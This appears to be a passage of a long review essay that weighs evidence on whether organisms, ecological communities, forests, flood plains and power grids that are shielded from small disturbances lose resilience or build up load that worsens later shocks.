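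After 42 generations, Bladon and colleagues let parents from all four populations care for larvae, and swapped some broods to separate the parents' influence from the larvae's. Fathers from the no-care populations left sooner than fathers from the other populations, with about a 76% higher chance of leaving at any given moment. Mothers stayed about as long as before. Five generations later, larvae from the no-care populations begged less, whichever kind of female they were placed with.

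The unused behaviours declined at different speeds, but disuse may not have been the only cause. The no-care beetles had also adapted to the absence of parental care. Their larvae had evolved larger jaws, and their parents prepared the carcass faster before the eggs hatched. Larvae that are better at feeding themselves might beg less for that reason alone.

Schaum and Collins (2014), in *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga*, tested the effect of constant conditions more directly. They grew 16 lineages of the single-celled alga *Ostreococcus* for 400 generations. They kept carbon dioxide at roughly today's level or at a level predicted for 2100, or changed it randomly once a week around one of these levels. They measured phenotypic plasticity by how much a lineage's oxygen production changed when carbon dioxide rose.

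Around today's carbon dioxide level, fluctuations raised phenotypic plasticity in 11 of the 16 lineages, and the average increase was about 1.7-fold. Under stable conditions at that level, plasticity didn't change significantly in 12 lineages and rose in the other four. Under stable high carbon dioxide, it fell in ten of the 16, but some of these lineages had stopped growing at the lower level, so their plasticity couldn't be measured properly. These counts only weakly support Schaum and Collins's claim that phenotypic plasticity degrades in constant environments. The algae also came from culture collections, so they may already have spent a long time in steady conditions and had little plasticity left to lose.

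Other laboratory results are mixed too. *Plasticity is a locally adapted trait with consequences for ecological dynamics* followed soil mites in constant, regularly changing and randomly changing environments. Their flexibility in age and size at maturity fell at first in all three, so constant conditions can't explain this initial loss. Flexibility in age then recovered, most of all in the two changing environments, but flexibility in size didn't. *Environmental heterogeneity does not affect levels of phenotypic plasticity in natural populations* found that fruit flies kept in a laboratory for more than 100 generations were about as flexible as freshly caught ones in everything except development time. *Keeping your options open* (Fragata, Lopes-Cunha and colleagues, 2016) likewise reports that flexibility in response to temperature persisted after adaptation to a stable environment.

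The delta smelt, a small and nearly extinct Californian fish, seems to have lost some flexibility in captivity. Smelt born late in the season normally mature faster, which lets them spawn at the same time as the others. LaCava, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning*, used a hatchery's complete family tree to compare fish with zero to nearly ten generations of captive ancestry. Late-born fish with more captive ancestry sped up their maturation less. LaCava and colleagues think this happened because hatchery staff keep breeding fish after the natural spawning peak, so fish that mature slowly still reproduce.

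All these fish grew up in the same hatchery, so the comparison is fairer than one between hatchery fish and river fish. However, the fish with the most captive ancestry also lived in the later years, so changes in how staff ran the hatchery could account for some of the difference. LaCava and colleagues expect less flexible fish to do worse in the wild, but they didn't release any to test this.

### Islands without predators

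In 2003, conservationists moved northern quolls, kitten-sized Australian marsupials, to an island without predators. *The perils of paradise* (2018) found that the quolls lost antipredator behaviours within 13 generations, which took 13 years according to Science News' *In a conservation catch-22, efforts to save quolls might endanger them*. Among quolls reared in captivity, those from the mainland population still reacted to the scent of dingoes but those from the island did not, so the animals' own experience can't explain the difference.

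Mutation alone is unlikely to have made the quolls less fearful so quickly. More likely, fear had become a disadvantage. The population soon outgrew what the island could support, and quolls that spent less time being wary may have found more food and left more young.

Animals can also lose a response through lack of experience, without any inherited change. Lahti and colleagues describe moose that grew up where people had wiped out the predators and were less watchful. When wolves returned, mothers that lost calves to them quickly became more watchful again, much as a pilot regains a skill with practice. Lack of experience with predators could also explain some of the tameness of wild island animals.

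Island lizards let a person come closer before fleeing than mainland lizards do, as Cooper and colleagues (2014) confirmed by combining many earlier studies. Within one lizard species, defensive responses had weakened most on small islands with few predators, and lizards on the oldest islands tended to be the most fearless, according to innovations report's *Predators and Isolation Shape the Evolution of ‘Island Tameness,’ Providing Conservation Insights*. That pattern fits a gradual loss, but these findings come from comparing places, not from tracking populations over time.

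Some guppies, unlike the quolls, kept their defensive behaviour when they faced fewer predators. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers moved guppies to a stream with fewer predators. After 16 years, or about 50 generations, the males had become more brightly coloured, but the fish still schooled for defence.

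### Why some unused responses persist

An animal has to build and maintain a physical defence all the time, whereas a behaviour may use almost no resources until something triggers it. California ground squirrels in one area have lived without rattlesnakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to the venom, but they still recognise a snake and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for about three million years, neither resist the venom nor recognise snakes.

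Rayner and colleagues list many cases in which a behaviour outlasted the physical trait that went with it, though they note that nobody has yet analysed the pattern quantitatively. One of their cases shows how a partial loss can go unnoticed. African weaverbirds throw out cuckoo eggs, which they can identify because their own eggs have distinctive, consistent colours. Weaverbirds introduced to islands without cuckoos are still as good at telling eggs apart, but their own eggs have become more variable and less distinctive, which makes foreign eggs harder to identify.

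An unused trait may also persist because it shares genes with a trait that is still in use. Lahti and colleagues thought this was likely for behaviour, but in 2009 nobody had demonstrated it directly in a natural population. Oostra and colleagues studied a relevant case, the rainforest butterfly *Bicyclus sanaos*. Its ancestors probably left the seasonal savannah about ten million years ago, and its forest stays green all year. The researchers raised 200 larvae at each of 19, 23 and 27°C and compared the adults with those of its savannah relative *B. anynana*.

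The forest butterfly's eyespots still changed with temperature. In the savannah species, temperature also changes the size of the abdomen relative to the body, which affects reproduction, but the forest species had lost that response. The same hormones regulate both responses in the savannah species, but this link evidently didn't preserve both in the forest species. The eyespot response may have survived because the forest butterflies sometimes still use it, since adults with small, dry-season eyespots occasionally turn up in the wild. Oostra and colleagues compared only two species, so they had to infer how the butterflies' ancestors responded to temperature.

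A species can keep phenotypic plasticity even if it very rarely needs it. In the model by Masel and colleagues, the environment occasionally changes and kills every individual that lacks plasticity. A large population keeps plasticity for an average of at least 100 million generations if more than 18 such changes occur, on average, in the time it would take to lose plasticity in a constant environment. If that time is 2,000 generations, one change every 110 generations is enough. For a species split into several linked populations, the requirement drops from 18 changes to 1.3, or about one every 1,500 generations.

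These changes preserve the response by killing individuals that lack it, not by giving individuals practice. If a quiet period lasts so long that no flexible individuals remain, the next change wipes out the population. That would be a clear case of collapse caused by success, but the extinction is an assumption of the model rather than a result.

Researchers disagree about whether real environments stay constant long enough for species to lose their flexibility. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV*, found in simulations that fixed traits take much longer to replace flexible ones than an environment is likely to stay stable. In simulations by Rago and colleagues, where flexibility always carried a fitness penalty, populations lost it when the environment changed about every 4,000 generations but kept it when changes came every generation. Populations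 that adapted quickly to each new environment were the most likely to lose their flexibility, because slower ones hadn't finished losing theirs when the next change came.

### Disuse or specialisation?

A population in constant conditions stops using some of its responses to disturbances, and it also adapts to those conditions. Sometimes this adaptation weakens a response. Occasional exposure to disturbances could then preserve the response only by limiting the adaptation.

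Sticklebacks, small fish that have repeatedly moved from the sea into lakes and rivers, seem to trade some of their tolerance for different salinities for faster growth in fresh water. Spence-Jones, Webster and colleagues (2025), in *Is phenotypic plasticity use-it-or-lose-it?*, raised fish from many wild populations at different salinities. Populations that had recently colonised fresh water could tolerate at least as wide a range of salinity as before. Most of the older freshwater populations had lost some of that tolerance, and the less flexible populations grew faster in fresh water.

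The best evidence that specialisation can weaken a population comes from copepods, which are tiny crustaceans. Brennan, deMayo and colleagues (2022), in *Loss of transcriptional plasticity but sustained adaptive capacity*, kept four lines of copepods for 20 generations in present-day seawater at 18 degrees and four in more acidic water at 22 degrees. They then moved some animals from each line into the other water. In the first generation after the move, the lines from present-day water changed the activity of 4,719 genes, while the lines adapted to warm, acidic water changed only 372.

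Constancy can't explain this gap, since both sets of lines had lived in equally constant conditions. Part of the gap may reflect the direction of the move, because warm, acidic water is more stressful for an animal that isn't used to it. By the third generation, the adapted lines matched the gene activity suited to present-day water. But they did so partly by evolving back, and lost genetic diversity they might need for a later change.

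When food was short, the adapted copepods were also less fertile, and their populations grew more slowly. Neither treatment included food shortage, so the two sets of lines had gone without it for equally long. The weakness therefore can't come from disuse of a response to hunger, but it can come from adapting to the warm, acid water.

| Case | Less exposure? | Capacity or sensitivity fell? | Did disuse cause it? | Worse against something new? |
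|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burying beetles | Yes, no care after hatching | Begging and fathers' care fell, mothers' care did not | In part at most | Not tested |
| Delta smelt | Yes, slow fish still got to breed | Yes | Probably | Expected, not tested |
| Marine algae in stable conditions | Yes | Not reliably | No clear loss to explain | No test of stable against varied histories |
| Rainforest butterfly | Yes, for about ten million years | One response lost, another kept | Plausible | Not tested |
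| Northern quolls | Yes | Yes | Probably, because unused fear was costly | Only an old predator's scent tested |
| Copepods | Yes, to present-day water | Yes | Mainly specialisation | Yes, food shortage |

Evidence is scarcest on how these species respond to new threats. Theodore Garland, who worked with Cooper on the lizard study, predicted in Scientific American's *Docile Island Animals Face Invader Threat* that tame island lizards would be much more vulnerable to invading predators. Rayner and colleagues cite a case that suggests a better outcome. Some freshwater sticklebacks had faced little danger from predators for up to 20,000 years and had lost much of their armour. When trout arrived, the sticklebacks quickly developed stronger antipredator behaviour, perhaps by building on what remained of their old responses.

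## Do communities with a history of disturbance cope better with a new kind?

A community of many species can respond to a disturbance by changing its mix of species, which a single species can't do. When a heatwave kills the sensitive microbes in a pond, hardier ones multiply in the space they leave, and within weeks the community may tolerate heat better. If such a history also helps against other kinds of disturbance, a sheltered community should cope worse with a new kind than one that has been disturbed before.

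Ecologists have tested this prediction by exposing communities with different histories of disturbance to a new kind, and their results conflict. Most of the evidence on pilots, controllers and animals doesn't include such a test.

### Heat, then acid

For *Disturbance history can increase functional stability*, Renes, Sjöstedt and colleagues (2020) collected bacteria from a Swedish lake and grew them at 13°C. Once a week for four weeks, they warmed four of the cultures for 15 hours to 25°C, about as hot as the lake gets, and four others to 35°C. Four more stayed at 13°C. A week after the last warming, they split each culture in two and added acid to one half, lowering its pH from 8 to 6. They then compared the two halves of each culture over the next six days. They lost one of the 35°C cultures in an accident, leaving three.

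The clearest result was for production, the rate at which the bacteria built new cell material. In cultures with a history of 35°C pulses, production in the acidified halves peaked at 156% of the level in their twins. The peak was 125% in cultures with a history of 25°C pulses and 107% in previously undisturbed ones. On the last day, production was significantly higher in the 35°C group than in the other two.

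This supports the claim less than it seems to. On average, the acid didn't reduce production in the undisturbed cultures, so they had nothing to recover from. The resistance formula from Shade and colleagues treats rises above normal and falls below it alike, and by that measure the undisturbed cultures were more resistant, scoring about 0.87 against 0.28. Renes and colleagues instead treat the rise above normal as a sign of tolerance.

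The heated cultures also started from a lower level, producing about a fifth less than the undisturbed ones towards the end of the heat pulses. If that gap persisted, their acidified halves ended up producing about 17% more than those of the undisturbed cultures, rather than the 46% we would get from comparing the two percentages alone.

Other measurements showed no benefit. Under acid, the 35°C group had between 57% and 83% as many bacteria as its untreated twins. The activity of two enzymes that help break down plant material didn't differ significantly between communities with different histories. The 35°C pulses also reduced the number of species, and the losses continued after the first pulse.

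Even repeated exposure to the same disturbance made these communities better at handling it by one measure and worse by another. The activity of one enzyme fell to 48%, 66% and 84% of the undisturbed level after the first three pulses of 35°C, and recovered fully after the fourth. But the number of bacteria held up through the first two pulses and then dropped to 40% after the third.

Nobody exposed the bacteria to acid before the heat pulses began. If the heated cultures did cope better with acid, the heat may have increased their tolerance, and the undisturbed cultures may not have lost any.

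### An overload in three bioreactors

Mills, Ijaz and Lens (2025), in *Environmental instability reduces shock resistance by enriching specialist taxa*, got the opposite result. They ran three bioreactors in which microbes broke down dairy wastewater and produced methane. The first had constant conditions. The second received three surges of feed at four times the normal strength. The third had a day at 15°C instead of the usual 37°C, a day at pH 3.8 and a dose of sulphide. Before this, one of the two disturbed reactors had also received a dose of ammonia and the other a doubling of its feed, but the paper's text and table disagree about which got the ammonia.

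Three weeks after the last of these disturbances, Mills and colleagues fed all three reactors at eight times the normal strength.

| History | Pollution removed before the overload | Lowest level after it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant conditions | 97.9% | 73.4% | Within a week |
| Mostly surges of feed | 97.0% | 66.9% | Within a week |
| Varied disturbances | 97.9% | 55.5% | Stuck at 70–75% until the trial ended |

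The reactor with the most exposure to extra feed did slightly worse than the one with none. Its three earlier surges had reduced pollution removal by 4.9, 5.0 and 9.1 percentage points, so the drops hadn't been getting smaller. The third reactor had been through varied conditions, like the training that helped Landman's pilots with surprises, yet it was the only one that failed to recover. Its performance gave no warning, since just before the overload it was removing as much pollution as the constant reactor. It also had the most diverse community, which many ecologists would have taken as a good sign.

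This contradicts the claim that sheltered systems cope worse, but with only one reactor per history, the ranking could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that the third reactor's microbes were still weakened by earlier disturbances. The reactor had four in about six weeks, and three quiet weeks may not have been enough for the microbes to recover, even though the reactor was working normally again.

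### A polluted river under ultraviolet light

In a third case, tolerance of one stress came with weakness against another. Kashian, Zuellig and colleagues (2007), in *The Cost of Tolerance*, compared the insects and other small animals living on the beds of two Colorado streams. Mining has probably polluted the Arkansas River with metals for more than 140 years, while nearby West Tennessee Creek has no known history of metal pollution. The researchers left trays of pebbles in both streams for 40 to 50 days for animals to settle on, then moved the trays to artificial streams in a greenhouse. For ten days they exposed some of the artificial streams to metals, some to ultraviolet-B radiation, some to both and some to neither.

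Metals reduced the number of animals by 88% in the community from the clean stream but by only 41% in the one from the polluted river. Ultraviolet light, by contrast, had no significant effect on the number of animals from the clean stream but significantly reduced the number from the polluted river, including a 41% drop in mayflies. Kashian and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which animals from the polluted river were more vulnerable to acid and to predatory stoneflies.

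Again there was only one stream for each history, and the streams differed in other ways. Midges made up 87% of the animals from the clean stream and 27% of those from the polluted river. Ultraviolet light wasn't new to either community, so the lamps only increased the dose. Strong sunlight reaches both streams, and the clean one was getting slightly more of it. The polluted river is also an unusual example of a history of disturbance, because its animals never had a period without metals in which to recover.

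### Why one history can both protect and harm

Ecologists explain these conflicting results with a model called co-tolerance, which is based on whether the species that tolerate one stress also tend to tolerate the other. In the version in *Managing for Interactions between Local and Global Stressors of Ecosystems*, a stress removes every species sensitive to it, and a second stress does further damage only if it affects the survivors. For example, if warming has already removed the reef fish that depend on live coral, fishing will reduce the number of species further only if some of the remaining fish are sensitive to fishing.

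An invented example shows how this works. A pond has room for 300 cells, and three species have 100 each. They tolerate different things:

| Species | Survives heat? | Survives acid? | Survives salt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes |

A heatwave can protect a pond against acid but make it more vulnerable to salt. In an undisturbed pond, acid kills C and leaves 200 cells, while salt kills A and also leaves 200. If a heatwave has already killed C, and A and B have grown to 150 cells each, acid kills nothing and all 300 cells survive, but salt leaves only the 150 cells of B.

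The protection works only if the survivors have time to multiply before the second stress. If that stress arrives right after the heat, when A and B still have 100 cells each, the heated pond has 200 cells left after acid, no more than the undisturbed pond, and only 100 after salt. If the calm lasts long enough for C to return from elsewhere and regain its share, both the protection and the harm disappear.

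Percentage losses can make a history of disturbance look more protective than it is. If acid is added straight after the heat, the heated pond loses none of its 200 cells, while the undisturbed pond loses a third of its 300, so both end up with 200. The experiments on lake bacteria and stream animals both measured losses against a baseline with the same history, so they could show smaller losses in previously disturbed communities even if those communities ended up no better off.

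In this model, a history of disturbance also never increases the number of species that survive in the pond. Two species survive acid with or without an earlier heatwave, but only one survives salt after a heatwave, compared with two without it. Moe, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2013) similarly argue in *Combined and Interactive Effects of Global Climate Change and Toxicants* that once pollution has removed the sensitive species, a community is less likely to contain one that can tolerate the next stress. That can't be the whole explanation for the Colorado streams, though, because Kashian and colleagues found about as many species in the polluted river as in the clean stream. Which species were present seems to have mattered more than how many there were.

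### Do tolerances go together?

Tolerance of one stress is most likely to come with tolerance of another when the same defence works against both. Heat and acid both damage proteins, and bacteria respond to both by making heat-shock proteins, which help refold the damaged ones. Renes and colleagues think this may explain why their 35°C pulses helped with acid, and suspect that 25°C was too mild to trigger the response. Similarly, *Resilience of Soil Microbial Communities to Metals and Additional Stressors* describes work in which soil bacteria that had become tolerant of one metal often tolerated others better too.

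A defence can also use up resources that an organism needs for something else. Kashian and colleagues cite an estimate that upkeep can take as much as 80% of an animal's energy even in clean water. Repairing damage from metals adds to this, and may leave too little energy to cope with ultraviolet light. But Kashian and colleagues didn't measure energy use, and they say the mechanism is unclear.

Data on individual species give a rough idea of how much a history of disturbance might help. In *Revisiting the classical biodiversity–ecosystem functioning and stability relationships in microbial microcosms*, eight of 16 bacterial species tolerated salt, and the only two that tolerated starvation were among them. If salt removed all the salt-sensitive species, the share that tolerated starvation would rise from an eighth to a quarter. But this is weak evidence of a link, because the same overlap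 would occur 23% of the time even if the two tolerances were unrelated.

There may be no general tendency towards protection or harm. Researchers often compare the effect of two stresses with a simple prediction, described in *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*, that adds up the separate effects:

$$S_{A,B} = S_A + S_B - C$$

Here $C$ is the value of some measure, such as the number of species, without any stress. $S_A$ and $S_B$ are its values under each stress alone, and $S_{A,B}$ is the predicted value under both. In the pond, heat, acid and salt each leave two of the three species when acting alone. The prediction for heat plus acid, or heat plus salt, is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 species. This is correct for heat plus salt but too low for heat plus acid, which leaves two species.

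In an experiment on the microbial films that coat riverbeds, the effects of 71% of the combinations of warming, water stress and pesticides did not differ significantly from this prediction, according to *Effects of multiple stressors on river biofilms depend on the time scale*. When the combined effect did differ, it was usually weaker than predicted, in 59% of cases after short exposure and 86% after long exposure. This increase fits the idea that communities need time to fill up with tolerant species.

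Reviews of such experiments disagree. Moe and colleagues cite one review that found effects in communities were mostly weaker than predicted, and another that concluded the opposite. No meta-analysis appears to have pooled the experiments most relevant here, which expose communities with different histories to a new kind of disturbance.

### Does disturbance favour generalists?

Many ecologists expect disturbance to favour generalists, which tolerate a wide range of conditions, and calm to favour specialists. If they are right, disturbed communities should also cope better with new kinds of disturbance, because they would contain more generalists. In the pond, B is a generalist. If the pond had contained only A and C, a heatwave would have left only A, and salt would then have killed everything.

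However, in both microbial experiments where the second disturbance differed from the first, the harshest or most varied history favoured specialists. Renes and colleagues suggest that the generalists in their lake water could not tolerate 35°C. The specialists that survived the heat kept up production in acidic conditions, so a community of specialists can cope well with a new disturbance if it happens to contain ones that tolerate it.

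Mills and colleagues counted 82 generalists and seven specialists in their constant reactor, compared with 39 and 18 in the variously disturbed one. They suggest that cold, acid and sulphide each favoured different specialists, which then did not help the community handle an overload. *Methanolinea*, a group of methane-producing microbes that includes acid-tolerant members, was part of the stable core of the community in the first two reactors but not in the variously disturbed one. This is surprising because that reactor had already been through a day of strong acid. The difference may have mattered because the overload made the reactors acidic.

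These counts may exaggerate the difference. Mills and colleagues used an index that classes a microbe as a generalist if it is spread evenly across the samples. In a reactor with constant conditions, a microbe could score as a generalist simply because nothing has made its numbers rise or fall.

### How long does the protection last?

Tolerance that fades once disturbances stop would be closer to loss through disuse than anything in the experiments so far. Renes, Bick and colleagues (2026) tested for this with salt in *Disturbance History Shapes Microbial Community Assembly and Predictability*. They grew stream bacteria in vessels and gave some vessels three small pulses of salt, then a pulse three times as strong either one or two weeks after the last small one. Other vessels received only the strong pulse.

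The strong pulse reduced the number of types of bacteria by about 17% in vessels with no history of salt. After a two-week gap, the reduction was only about 3%, and after a one-week gap the number was about 30% higher than in similar vessels without the strong pulse. Most of the advantage therefore disappeared after one more quiet week, or about five generations of bacteria. Nothing could enter the vessels from outside, so the extra types were probably already present in numbers too small to detect. The researchers also didn't measure recovery directly, and having more types of bacteria doesn't guarantee it.

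Repeated exposure to salt made little difference to how bacteria in a Louisiana marsh responded to another dose. For *Bacterial community response to novel and repeated disturbances*, Halbrook, Wilber and colleagues (2024) added salt to eight plots every month for two years, then salted those plots and eight previously untreated ones. The bacterial community changed significantly after one day in the newly salted plots and after three days in the repeatedly salted ones. Both soon returned to roughly their earlier state. Even this small difference is uncertain, because the bacteria in plots without added salt also changed significantly on two of the sampling days. The "novel" disturbance in the title is a first dose of the same salt, in a brackish marsh whose salinity often changes anyway.

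Coral reefs provide a much longer record. Corals bleach when heat disrupts their partnership with the algae that live inside them, and many then die. Hughes, Kerry and colleagues (2021) compared five mass bleaching events on the Great Barrier Reef in *Emergent properties in the responses of tropical corals to recurrent climate extremes*. They measured heat in degree-weeks, which combine how hot the water was with how long the heat lasted. In 1998, a reef had a 50% chance of bleaching severely at about 6.6 degree-weeks, but in 2002 it took about 10.9 to reach the same risk. By 2016, after 14 years without a mass bleaching, corals had become more sensitive again, but a year later they were much more resistant.

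The contrast between regions was even larger. In 2020, a reef exposed to eight degree-weeks had a 99% chance of severe bleaching in the south, which had largely escaped bleaching since 2002, but only a 4% chance in the north, which had bleached badly in 2016.

The heat of 2016 had killed many of the north's heat-sensitive corals, leaving fewer that could bleach. These deaths account for much of the north's resistance, although it looks like a tolerance that fades without exposure. If such corals grow back during a long calm, the recovered reef will bleach more easily. A milder second bleaching is common elsewhere too, and *Marine heatwaves modulate the genotypic and physiological responses of reef‐building corals* gives the death of weaker corals and the acclimatisation of survivors as possible reasons.

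Following individual corals helps to separate these explanations, because the death of its neighbours can't make a colony more tolerant. *Short-term improvement of heat tolerance in naturally growing Acropora corals in Okinawa* reports that colonies became more tolerant. But those that had shrunk after the 2016 bleaching bleached more severely in 2017, probably because they had little energy in reserve.

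Tolerance can also fade through evolution within a species. Moe and colleagues report that a population of worms in the Hudson River lost its tolerance of cadmium within 9 to 18 generations of a clean-up.

### How well the communities fit the chain

In this table, the sheltered community is the one with less exposure to the earlier disturbance.

| Case | Less exposure? | Capacity or sensitivity fell? | Did disuse cause it? | Worse against something new? |
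|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake bacteria, heat then acid | Yes | No earlier test | Not tested | Lower production, but no clear deficit on other measures |
| Bioreactors | Yes | No sign of it | No loss to explain | No, the sheltered reactor did best |
| Colorado streams | Yes, to metals | Less tolerant of metals, but no earlier test | Not tested | No, it coped better with extra ultraviolet light |
| Stream bacteria, repeated salt | Yes, for one more week | Protection of richness shrank | Probably | Not tested |
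| Louisiana marsh | Yes | Slightly less resistant, but no earlier test | Not tested | Not tested |
| Great Barrier Reef | Yes, for 14 years or more | Yes, resistance to heat | Possibly, or sensitive corals grew back | Not tested |

The salt pulses and the coral record are the best evidence that a community's tolerance fades after exposure stops, but in both, the disturbance was a familiar kind. In the three cases with a different second disturbance, researchers compared communities only after their histories had diverged and didn't check how well each would have coped before then.

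## Does stopping small fires, floods and blackouts make the large ones worse?

Forest fires, floods and blackouts are the cases people most often cite as proof that too much protection leads to collapse. For example, firefighters put out almost every small fire for decades, and then one burns out of control. Most of the evidence points to accumulated load rather than a lost ability to recover. While people suppressed the small events, something built up that made the next large one more harmful.

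Holling and Meffe (1996) argued in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* that when managers reduce the natural variation in a system, it becomes less resilient to outside disturbances. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should preserve the critical types and ranges of that variation. The argument doesn't depend on why resilience falls, so it applies both to a forest full of dead wood and to one that has lost its fire-tolerant trees, although the two need different remedies.

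### How fuel builds up

In a dry forest that burns often, a typical fire stays near the ground and burns dead needles, fallen branches and young trees. If a crew puts the fire out, that material stays and more falls on top of it. The next fire has more to burn, so it burns hotter, is more likely to reach the treetops and is harder to stop. *Systems thinking and wildland fire management* (Thompson, Dunn and Calkin, 2017) describes this pattern, in which success at putting out fires now leads to failure later.

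Suppose a forest gains one unit of fuel a year, and every fire burns all the fuel that has built up. Fires every 10 years burn 10 units each, and fires every 50 years burn 50 units each. Either way, 100 units burn per century, so if damage is proportional to fuel, suppressing small fires doesn't change the total damage. If damage grows with the square of the fuel, the ten small fires do 10 × 10² = 1,000 units of damage per century, and the two large ones do 2 × 50² = 5,000. In this example, the fires get bigger, but the trees don't become any worse at surviving or regrowing after a fire of a given size.

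Fuel can build up slowly in real forests. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) used a rate of 0.036 tonnes per hectare per year for medium-sized dead branches in the western United States, derived from another model. Over 102 years, that adds 3.7 tonnes per hectare, about a third of the standard amount in the paper's simulation. The extra fuel raised average fire severity by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 (unburnt) to 3.

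Fire suppression isn't always what causes fuel to build up. In southern Europe, fuel has accumulated because people left the countryside and stopped managing the land, according to *Wildfire risk as a socioecological pathology* (Fischer, 2016). Letting more fires burn there might still reduce the fuel.

### The fires that escape

Suppression also changes which fires burn, even if no extra fuel builds up. Crews can easily put out a mild fire but can do little about an intense one in hot, windy weather. Suppose a forest has eight mild fires and two severe ones in a summer, and crews put out all the mild ones. The severe share rises from 20% to 100%, although there are still only two severe fires. Kreider and colleagues call this the suppression bias.

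Almost no landscape is free of fire suppression to compare with, so researchers used a simulation to measure its effects. They simulated the same fires under five policies, from no suppression to the most that crews could achieve, and varied either the dryness or the amount of fuel. Earlier simulated fires didn't affect later ones, so fuel left behind by suppression couldn't explain any difference between the policies.

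In the simulation with maximum suppression, the average share of a fire that burned at high severity was more than double the share without suppression. Average severity rose by 0.21, about as much as it would from 102 years of drying under a high-emissions climate scenario. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burnt area, compared with 4% without suppression. The 91% is close to the 98% in US records, so the simulation with maximum suppression is realistic in this respect.

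The simulation also included a "progressive" policy, under which crews let mild fires spread and fight hotter ones harder. The policies differed in how quickly the burnt area grew as conditions got worse:

| Policy | Years for burnt area to double as the climate dries | Years for burnt area to double as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 39 | 94 |
| Maximum suppression | 14 | 19 |
| Progressive suppression | 44 | 133 |

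These are rates of growth, though, and maximum suppression starts from a much smaller burnt area. Suppression made the average fire more severe, but it made no individual fire worse, because the simulated crews could only shrink a fire or put it out. To show that suppression makes large fires worse, researchers need evidence about fuel, which this comparison deliberately left out.

Suppression can also greatly reduce burning. In simulations of a Mediterranean landscape, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* found that strong, active suppression reduced the burnt area by up to about 89%. It also lowered the share of that area burnt in large fires, which was 82–85% without suppression. A different firefighting strategy reduced the burnt area by only about 9%, so the benefit depends heavily on which fires crews can stop.

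### Houses behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off its flood plain. Property builds up in the path of the next flood, but the water the levee holds back flows away, so it doesn't add to that flood the way unburnt fuel adds to the next fire.

*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new levees raised the rate of home building by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. The effect weakened but lasted for decades. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combines records of thousands of US levees with about 70 years of land-use data. It finds that after levees were built, urban growth on the protected flood plains accelerated more than in the surrounding counties. This "levee effect" was stronger in the central and western United States, and in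 some counties growth slowed instead.

Towns may also build levees where they already expect to grow, so some of the development behind them might have happened anyway. The levee effect doesn't seem inevitable. Ding and colleagues found that it had gradually reversed, and they suggest that laws and regulations were responsible.

Building more houses behind a levee doesn't necessarily cancel out its benefit. Suppose 100 houses stand on a flood plain that floods once every ten years, and a levee reduces the floods to one a century. The average falls from ten flooded houses a year to one. Developers would have to add 900 houses to bring the average back to ten, but a single flood would then hit 1,000 houses instead of 100.

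UC Davis researchers estimated that levees in the Sny Island district on the Mississippi prevented $51 million a year in flood damage. But they also found that when a levee fails or water flows over it, the long-term damage can be far worse than if the levee had never been built.

Protection can attract investment in other industries too. Holling described how hatcheries on the west coast of North America made salmon catches larger and more predictable, which encouraged more fishing and more investment in it. The extra fishing wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks locally. The industry then depended on a few hatchery-supported stocks, whose productivity began to fall. The investment was an accumulated load, but the wild stocks were lost to overfishing rather than disuse.

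### Blackouts and sandpiles

Power lines run closer to their limits as demand for electricity grows and companies try to get more out of the lines they have. After a blackout, engineers upgrade the system. If operators prevent small blackouts without adding capacity, engineers may make fewer upgrades, and more of the grid may be close to its limits when a line fails. The power it carried then moves to lines that can't carry it, and they fail too.

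In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues argued that North American blackout records fit this picture. In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues then simulated a grid that engineers keep upgrading and found that some ways of preventing small blackouts can make large ones more frequent.

A simpler model shows how this kind of trade-off can arise. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, studied a network in which each point has three neighbours and can hold two grains of sand. A third grain makes it topple and send one grain to each neighbour, which may make them topple too. Each grain has a probability $\epsilon$ of disappearing as it moves, so a toppling removes $3\epsilon$ grains on average. One new grain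 arrives at each step. For the amount of sand to stay steady, the average number of topplings per step, $\langle s \rangle$, must satisfy

$$3\epsilon\,\langle s \rangle = 1$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the average is about 6.7 topplings per step. A controller who chooses where new grains tend to land can change how often cascades occur, but not this average. If cascades occur on 99% of steps, the average cascade has about 6.7 topplings. If the controller cuts this to 5% of steps, the average cascade has about 133. The very largest cascades also become more likely.

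Suppression is still the best policy in this model if damage is proportional to the number of topplings, because the total damage is the same and there are more quiet days. Noël and colleagues found that when damage rises faster than the number of topplings, the best policy is often to allow some cascades. The answer in the forest example also depended on how steeply damage rises with size.

Real grids may not behave like sandpiles. The main evidence that they do is that blackout sizes follow a power law, meaning that the probability of a blackout affecting more than $x$ customers is roughly $Cx^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If $\alpha$ were 1.2, blackouts affecting more than 100,000 customers would be about 16 times as rare as those affecting more than 10,000. Sandpiles can produce this pattern, but so can other processes. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power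 grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) traced it to city sizes, which also follow a power law, and found that $\alpha$ was remarkably similar for US blackouts and US cities. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, which analysed 19 years of North American blackouts, also questioned the sandpile explanation.

The historical trend doesn't settle the matter either. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) quotes an analysis by Hines and colleagues, who found that large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006 despite efforts to prevent them. That could mean the efforts backfired, or that they only offset growing demand. The evidence that preventing small blackouts causes large ones still comes from models.

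### Is any of this loss through disuse?

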